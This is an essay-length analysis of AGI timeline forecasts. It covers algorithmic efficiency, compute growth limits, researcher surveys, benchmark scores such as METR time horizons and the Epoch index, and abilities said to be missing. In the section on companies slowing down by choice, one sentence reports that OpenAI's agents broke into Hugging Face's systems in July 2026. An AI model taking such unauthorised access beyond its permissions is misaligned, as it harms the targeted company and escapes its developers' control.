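Better algorithms would have shortened the route to GPT-4. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an earlier one. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed falls to a third every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about threefold a year, but bases this on the falling cost of running models rather than training them.

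Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Because this put every model on one scale, the researchers could estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given ability was falling. *From AGI to ASI* gives their estimate as about sixfold a year.

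Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though its author says his guess might change from day to day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at successive models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any before them.

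The table below applies each rate to the 3.6 years since GPT-4's release.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to train a model as good as GPT-4 on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 2-fold | 52,000 years |
| 80,000 Hours | 3-fold | 12,000 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1,000 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 160 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 3 months |

The team of 1998 could not have made such gains, even though three months sounds feasible. Later developers can train a small model on the output of a bigger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute, but only after someone had trained BERT. In 1998 there was no stronger model to copy, and there was far less text online to learn from.

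At the other rates, the job would still have taken more than a century. So, as far as these estimates can measure, no idea anyone has had yet would have made GPT-4 possible in 1998. But the example assumes that the ideas were already available. Researchers didn't have the Transformer until 2017, and faster computers alone would not have given it to them.

### How much came from better algorithms

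*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that over several decades, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. She warned that this was probably optimistic, since people notice and measure progress more readily where it is fast.

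*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. By that estimate, better algorithms account for a little over a third of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight, less than the 22 they would have expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers'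 estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to 76-fold, which left most of the gain unexplained.

They found a possible explanation when they trained models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one piece at a time and carry a memory forward. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error falls as aC^(−α) for an LSTM and bC^(−β) for a Transformer, where C is training compute. If we work out how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer and divide it by the Transformer's compute, we get:

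gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the Transformer has the same advantage at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found that β was larger, so the advantage grows with compute. It rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold over the small range they tested. They then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
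| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both produce much larger gains with more compute. Most of the progress that looked like steady invention may have come from using a few inventions on increasingly large computers.

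This supports the argument that researchers were waiting for computers, but it also shows how much a single idea can contribute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the Transformer's 352-fold advantage equals about four years of growth, so without it language models in 2023 would have been roughly that far behind. That is a real delay, but a small part of seventy years of AI research.

Slow computers may also have delayed the ideas. A test with 10¹⁵ operations, about the size at which the eightfold advantage appears, would have taken 17 minutes on the best supercomputer of 1998 but more than three weeks at the speed Moravec gives for ordinary AI programs that year. Few researchers could have tried many designs at the slower speed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by researchers at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and found that the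 largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. McCarthy's missing Einsteins might have needed faster machines to tell which of their ideas were good.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the progress depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the kind of change that Gundlach and colleagues describe and found its effect negligible. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude and ran no experiments on training data. It suspects that better data explains a large part of the progress, since developers now filter their text carefully and spend billions of dollars on it. It also notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

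### Why growth may slow around 2030

If most of the progress came from growing compute, the pace depends on that growth continuing. 80,000 Hours argues that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve more slowly, because several inputs can't keep growing at their current rates.

Money is one limit on further growth in training compute. Companies are already building data centres that could, in 2028, train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Another hundredfold increase would require trillions of dollars, which the companies could afford if AI earned trillions. Their revenue from the most advanced models is growing more than threefold a year, but it is still only about $100 billion a year.

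The supply of chips may be harder to increase than funding. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. For years, AI companies could expand quickly by taking over TSMC capacity previously used for mobile phones, but AI chips now fill about half of its most advanced production. After one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. According to 80,000 Hours, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year. A ninefold increase would then take about five years, compared with two years at today's rate of tripling each year.

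Electricity could also run short. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would need 40% or more. Countries have expanded their power supply that much before, but building the plants takes time.

80,000 Hours expects that progress which used to take two years would take three to five if growth in compute slowed, and five to seven if growth in the number of researchers slowed too. Better algorithms would not fully make up for scarce compute, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a limit on compute could greatly slow algorithmic progress itself.

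*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this could happen with an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the model's ability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms make no difference until compute catches up. But the paper also suggests that, because researchers expected compute to keep growing, they may have found algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that don't need more of it, and progress would then slow less than the history suggests.

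Other forecasters expect a slowdown at about the same time. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, projects a gradual decline in compute growth. *From AGI to ASI* says current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade, but that continued growth is just as plausible. Demski, drawing on Nesov's estimates, expected the money to run out around 2028. But in his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen he also argued that before then AI only has to become good enough at the work that speeds up AI research, and that its other abilities could catch up with humans later.

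Spending had not slowed by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled in one quarter. Overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. 80,000 Hours gives threefold, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

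Companies can also slow down by choice. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause of a few weeks hardly changes a forecast measured in years. A longer pause would matter more, although chip factories would keep running and developers could make up some of the lost time afterwards.

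### An early peak and a long tail

A slowdown in compute growth changes the shape of an AGI forecast as well as its average date. Suppose we don't know how much effective compute AGI requires, and give each further tenfold increase a 10% chance of being enough if the earlier ones weren't. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, the chance of AGI would be 10% in every year that began without it. If growth slowed after 2029 so that each tenfold increase took three years, the chance would then fall to about 3.5% a year.

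The table compares the two cases, starting from the beginning of 2027.

| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2029 | 27% | 27% |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 65% | 43% |
| AGI by the end of 2046 | 88% | 60% |
| Median date | 2033 | 2040 |

The 10% is invented, but the shape of the distribution doesn't depend on it. With a slowdown, the most likely single years are 2027 to 2029, although the median is more than ten years later. So someone can think AGI is unusually likely to arrive in the next few years and still expect it to take longer. Aschenbrenner used the same reasoning to explain why AGI might arrive in this particular decade.

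80,000 Hours gives about a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects in the next few years, a 30% chance that this will happen somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance to everything else, including a wait of decades. It says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

Such a forecast also has to change sharply if the early years pass without AGI. In the example, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the median remaining wait is almost twenty years, compared with under seven if growth had continued. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks a lack of ideas is holding back AGI more than a lack of compute, would doubt that there is an early peak.

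## How much of the distance to human-level ability has been covered

Instead of predicting how compute or ideas will grow, a forecaster can ask how far AI has already come and how long that took. The share of the distance to human-level ability that a field has covered is its fractional progress. Suppose the field covered a share *f* in *T* years. At the same rate the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years, so the time remaining is:

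T/f − T = T(1 − f)/f

### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, wrote *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012 after returning to a conference in his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. He guessed that in twenty years the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, without speeding up. A few others at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

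If the first twenty years covered 10% of the distance, the whole distance would take 200 years at the same rate, or 400 years if they covered 5%. Subtracting those twenty years leaves 180 to 380.

Over the next five years, Hanson asked the question of about 15 researchers he met at talks and workshops. He asked them about their field as people had understood it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field by what went well. The table gives some of their answers and the time remaining if progress continues at a constant rate.

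| Researcher and year of answer | Field | Progress in twenty years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) | Already past human level | 0 |
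| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, an analysis by a research project on the future of AI, combines these answers by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human-level ability. It finds a median of 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer gives exactly this figure, since 400 years minus the 20 that had already passed and the 8 from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

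The assumption about the median field could be wrong in either direction. AGI might need only a few fields, or it might need one that doesn't exist yet. Fields can also merge, as they partly have in language models, so that one method brings progress in several at once.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 352 respondents, 111 said how long they had worked in their area and what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. AI Impacts used 107 of these answers, leaving out the four that put the area at or beyond human level.

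| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Named a broad field, such as machine learning | 69 | 32 |
| Named a narrow field, such as robotics | 70 | 44 |

The median of 36 years gives 2056, the same median date respondents gave when asked directly. The sizes of the two groups in the last rows can't be quite right, because they add up to more than 107. The difference between the groups' answers is also odd, because the broad field should take longer. All of machine learning presumably can't reach human level until each of its parts has.

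Hanson had spoken only to people with at least twenty years' experience, which seems to explain part of the difference between the surveys. But only eight people in the 2016 survey had that much experience. With eight answers, a 93% confidence interval for the median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, so the figure of 142 years is very rough.

The experienced researchers may have reported no less progress than the others. Someone with six years' experience, the median in the survey, would produce the overall median of 36 years by answering 13%, and someone with twenty years' experience would produce 142 years by answering 12%. If people tend to say "about an eighth" however long they have worked, the calculation mostly measures the length of their careers. AI Impacts suggests two other possible explanations, that most of the progress was recent or that newcomers overestimate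 the progress they have seen.

### What acceleration does to the division

In the 2016 survey, 67% of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said the first half. A researcher with a six-year career would be comparing roughly the first three years with the last three. Of Hanson's respondents, four reported acceleration, three saw none, two saw a slowdown, and six gave no answer or may not have been asked.

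Suppose that the rate of progress doubles every *d* years and keeps doing so. The time remaining is then:

s = d × log₂[1 + (1 − f)/f × (1 − 2^(−T/d))]

The table applies this to three answers about the past twenty years.

| Rate of progress | 5% covered | 10% covered | 20% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 years | 180 years | 80 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 | 32 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 | 20 |
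| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 | 11 |

Even a slow acceleration therefore shortens the remaining time from centuries to decades. It also makes the fraction already covered matter much less. With constant progress, having covered 5% rather than 10% adds 200 years, but if progress doubles in speed every ten years, it adds only nine.

The growth of computing is one reason to doubt that progress is constant. At the pace Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010, training compute grew almost 3,000-fold in twenty years. If that growth covered only 5% of the distance, covering the remaining 95% at the same rate would require compute to grow by a further factor of about 10⁶⁵, more than any computer could ever provide. Someone who thinks ideas matter far more than compute could reply that progress never depended much on this growth. If it did, the last tenfold increases in compute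 must cover a larger share of the distance than the first ones did.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that the answers Hanson collected implied much later dates than those from researchers who forecast a date directly. She thought Hanson might have happened to ask people in slow fields, or that his own view might have influenced the conversations. People also tend to underestimate how long their projects will take when asked for a finishing date. They may also expect the fraction covered to grow exponentially without thinking of that as "acceleration". She also considered that one or both questions may be too hard for the answers to mean anything.

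### Language since Hanson asked

Language is the field where we can best check the answers of Hanson's respondents. At a constant rate of progress, Cardie's answer implies human-level ability in 2093, and Kautz's implies 2196. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got full marks for reading and writing in *A Definition of AGI*, which tests models on ten human abilities. By that standard, AI reached human-level ability in language about 12 years after Cardie answered and 9 years after Kautz did.

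If Cardie and Kautz were both right about the past, progress in language became about seven times as fast after Cardie's answer and about twenty times as fast after Kautz's. Kautz had noticed a clear acceleration in the previous five years. Applied to Cardie's answer, the formula for a rate that doubles every five years would have given 11 years, which is very close to what happened, but nobody could have known in 2013 that this was the right rate to choose.

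However, the reading and writing tests cover much less than researchers mean by language. They include finding typing errors, writing a paragraph about exercise and looking up a warranty period in a document. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, had told Hanson in 2014 that machines still had far to go in answering deeper questions. GPT-5 answers many of these, but it scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which the study counts as part of memory. The forecasts for language were therefore much too late if human level means reading and writing as well as an educated adult, but GPT-5 had not reached human level if that also requires not inventing facts.

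### Ten abilities and their average

Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors gave each ability in *A Definition of AGI* ten points, for a total of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
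| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses this table, although companies have since released much stronger models.

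The two models came out 2.4 years apart, so the total rose by about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 3.4 years, and AGI would arrive in January 2029. Hanson did the same calculation, but used his respondents' guesses for the fraction of the distance covered instead of test results.

But three of the ten abilities didn't improve. If memory storage, memory retrieval and speed stay where they were, the total can't exceed 77, even with full marks for everything else. The line can reach 100 only if gains in mathematics and vision continue after those abilities reach full marks, which is impossible.

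A short formula shows why the average always errs in this direction. If ability *i* has xᵢ points and gains rᵢ a year, the date from the total lies *t* years ahead, where:

t = Σ(10 − xᵢ) / Σrᵢ

If every ability is improving, this estimate is an average of the times they would take separately, weighted toward the fastest-improving ones. It can't be longer than the time for the slowest ability, which is the time that matters if AGI requires all ten. Working memory, for example, gained two points in 2.4 years and needed six more, so at that rate it would not reach human level until late 2032. Extrapolation gives no date for an ability that isn't improving.

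Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The scores s₁ to sₙ are percentages of full marks, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product, so a single zero makes the result zero. At *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati takes the average of Mₚ over *p* from −1 to 1 as his overall measure.

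| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's overall measure | 7% | 24% |

He used an earlier version of the scores, which gave GPT-5 58%. He also replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The size of that number affects GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% and, to some extent, his overall measure. The example still shows how much one weak ability can matter. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 30% of full marks, the ordinary average would gain only three points, while the geometric mean would rise to about 54%.

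Models can also improve quickly at an ability on which they once scored zero. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems, and a little over two years later GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. A lack of progress over 2.4 years shows that the average is an unreliable guide to when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't show that the missing ability is far away.

### The length of tasks

The AI evaluators at METR measure progress by how much human working time a task represents. They pay skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which in its usual form is:

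P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

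METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes when it released the current set of tasks in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months. METR had calculated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a figure of about four months.

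*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up too large a share of the companies' computing budgets to keep expanding so fast.

The newest values are also the least certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-4 could be from about three and a half to five and a half months. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this one score did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating, because it was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the task length at which the models succeed 80% of the time barely changed, from 66 to 70 minutes, so some of the apparent jump may be noise. METR (2026) found that the results also depend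 on how task difficulty is modeled. For example, capping tasks at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When Metavert checked the tracker's log in October, it found no later entry. So the best-known measure of AI progress has stopped giving reliable values for the strongest models.

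Suppose we extend the trend from Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. The table shows when the horizon would reach three possible end points.

| Length of task | Doublings needed from 12 hours | Reached if it doubles every 4 months | Reached if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 2030 | 2033 |

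The longest end point is almost 500 times the shortest, but choosing it delays the date by only three to five years. As with Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude, a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly where AGI lies, as long as it is on the scale and the trend continues.

The measured horizon also applies only to the kinds of tasks METR tested. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, though it found similar growth rates in the other areas it studied. A kind of work with a horizon a thousand times shorter would be ten doublings behind, which is between three and six years at the two rates in the table. So the route could still be fairly short despite large differences between fields, but only if the horizon in every field keeps growing.

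The required success rate makes a similar difference. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 held at very high success rates, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, more than 2,000 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Nobody can check this with the current tasks. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that checking it would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

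METR's tasks are also cleaner than the work in most jobs. Each one is self-contained and comes with instructions and a clear test of success, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours without knowing the company or its software. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of a program scoring it. METR warns against reading too much into horizons of months or years, because most projects of that length require people to work together.

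### An index without an end point

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. It uses the single scale that Ho and colleagues developed for models and benchmarks. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
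| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

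The months after GPT-4 show the risk of extrapolating from a short period. The best score rose by less than three points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A forecaster who extended that trend in May 2024 would have expected a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 in about 15 years, but Anthropic released it in two. Hanson's respondents may have made the same mistake by assuming that a slow period would continue. The present fast period could also end.

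Unlike *A Definition of AGI*, the index has no score that represents a human. Globaia, a website that charts the data, explains that the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. The index gives no basis for placing human level at 180 rather than 250, but at 14 points a year, the best models would reach 180 about 11 months after GPT-6 Astra and 250 after about six years.

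Giving people the same benchmarks wouldn't necessarily solve this. The method assumes that a test that is hard for one model is hard for the others, which holds well enough for Epoch AI to predict models' scores on other benchmarks. But people and models find different things hard. Most adults would do badly on doctoral science questions and well at remembering yesterday's conversation, while GPT-5 does the reverse, so a single scale can't accurately represent both.

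### Is general intelligence on the scale?

All these calculations assume that ability lies on a single scale and that AGI is somewhere on it. Norvig's answer to Hanson shows how this assumption can fail even within one field. He said that machines had gone from unusable to usable in speech recognition and translation, had far surpassed people at finding relevant facts, and still had far to go on deeper questions. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) found this answer hard to turn into a percentage. Programs for constraint satisfaction had passed human level by the 1990s, according to two of Hanson's respondents, without bringing general intelligence noticeably closer.

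Human psychology offers some support for a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so one number summarises their differences fairly well. AI models' benchmark scores are similarly correlated. But these correlations only help to rank existing people or models, and don't guarantee that improving some abilities will improve the rest. For example, GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain came from storing memories.

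Other abilities are missing from the scales altogether. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen, to measure the mind and not the body. A model could therefore score 100%, and count as AGI by the paper's definition, without being able to use a screwdriver. None of these measures directly tests whether a model can invent the kind of mathematical concepts that Benson-Tilsen asks for. For him, treating a rising score as proof that AGI is on the way would be another case of the first-step fallacy.

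An ability that a scale leaves out can still improve quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The previous version had scored 27.6%, and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. Anthropic says the model also improved on robot tasks it had never been trained on. This is a company's account of its own product, and controlling a simulated robot is easier than working in a real kitchen. But the result weakens the assumption that physical skills must lag decades behind the abilities on the scale.

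The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick called this model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning general but very uneven. Someone who agrees may think AGI is already here, while someone who requires every ability to reach a human level may not foresee any date for the slowest one. They could accept every score in this section and still disagree, because the scores don't determine how much a weakness should count.

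A forecaster can at least make the assumption explicit. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that AGI only requires doing METR's kind of task at greater length, and that if so it will arrive by 2033. The trend then supports a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. A higher estimate needs a separate argument about when AGI would arrive if it depends on something the trend doesn't measure.

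## The abilities said to be missing, and what became of earlier obstacles

People who think the trends leave something out usually have a particular ability in mind. The main candidates are learning on the job, learning from little data, planning long projects, reliability and original thought. But the August 2025 essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* holds that something must be missing from current AI, though it is getting harder to say what.

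### Continual learning

Continual learning means that a system keeps what it learns from experience after its release. A new employee gets better at the job over several weeks, but a language model doesn't, because its developers fix its weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) before release. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often put this ability at the top of their list of what is missing, and it was the first reason Dwarkesh Patel gave for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading companies do. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told journalists before the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would come when AI could learn continuously.

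In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that companies are slow to use AI because the models still lack abilities that most jobs require, not only because new technology takes time to spread. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once and that an AGI should be able to do the same. Patel still expects AGI within ten or twenty years. Missing abilities may not fully explain the slow adoption, since a company might trust a new employee with its customers' data before it trusted an AI.

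Byrnes makes a more fundamental argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a model is pretrained to imitate someone who is learning a new subject. That person's brain changes over weeks, but the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. To keep imitating the person, the model would have to work out, using only the temporary activity of its network, the result of millions of small changes to a learner's weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get that result is to run the learning algorithm and make the changes. The system would then be learning because engineers had given it a learning algorithm, not because it had imitated one.

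He illustrates this with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. A language model is trained on text that omits the subject entirely, then given several textbooks on it in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment. The ideas have to be learned in order, because eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. A human student's brain changes as the student slowly comes to understand the early chapters, before reading the later ones, while the model's weights stay the same throughout.

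One reply is that a model can take notes. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), and information can't move back to an earlier layer during a pass, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on each other. But when the model writes a token and then reads it, the result from the last layer goes back into the first. With L layers, writing T tokens allows up to T × L steps in sequence. Byrnes answers that notes are just more textbook, which the model still has to understand with its old weights. Each token also carries little information, at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits if the model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens. Later layers can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the first layers receive little more than the words themselves.

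One participant in the discussion accepted that current models would fail the linear-algebra test, but thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suited its own early layers, and to try another explanation when the first didn't help.

Other readers objected that training is no longer mainly imitation. Since o1 it has also included reinforcement learning, through which a model can pick up ways of thinking that nobody wrote down. The objection weakens any claim that models can only reproduce human thinking. Byrnes believes, though not very firmly, that the models' abilities still come mostly from imitation. His better answer is that the weights are fixed after either kind of training, so a model that learned to solve problems by trial and error still can't keep what it learns from the customers who later use it.

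Byrnes's evidence that notes can't replace changes to the weights is indirect. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models tend to fail on private code that has many connected parts and is unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit his view, but they are also consistent with models being bad at learning from their context window and gradually getting better at it.

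Engineers can try several fixes without giving up language models. They could keep retraining a model on its own experience, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding models for writing short notes that improve their later work, though its author had not tested the idea. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to read a document. That network immediately produces a small set of changes to the language model's weights, replacing thousands of ordinary training steps.

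Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning, and absorbing a document is certainly much less than mastering a trade. But Doc-to-LoRA does change the weights, which is the step he considers essential. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers spent years on the wrong problems. If so, their slow progress is weak evidence of how hard the right ones are.

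### Sample efficiency

Learning on the job also requires learning from very little data, because no employee sees trillions of examples. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still progressing towards driving in snow and on motorways. The sceptic who put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% cites AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that trained on 971,000 human games of StarCraft II and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

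These ratios exaggerate the difference. A teenager has spent sixteen years learning to see and move before the first driving lesson, with a brain that evolution shaped for learning. Waymo also wants its cars to drive much more safely than teenagers, who are dangerous drivers. Still, the machines need far more practice than people do to acquire a new skill.

Demski's main reason to think this can change is the BabyLM Challenge, whose larger track allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Benson-Tilsen had some reason to be unimpressed by models at the level of GPT-2, because their results don't show how much data greater abilities would need. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and ten trillion is already about 75,000 times the BabyLM limit. Even a 300-fold reduction in data, which Benson-Tilsen doubts will come soon, would leave a model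 training on about 250 times that limit.

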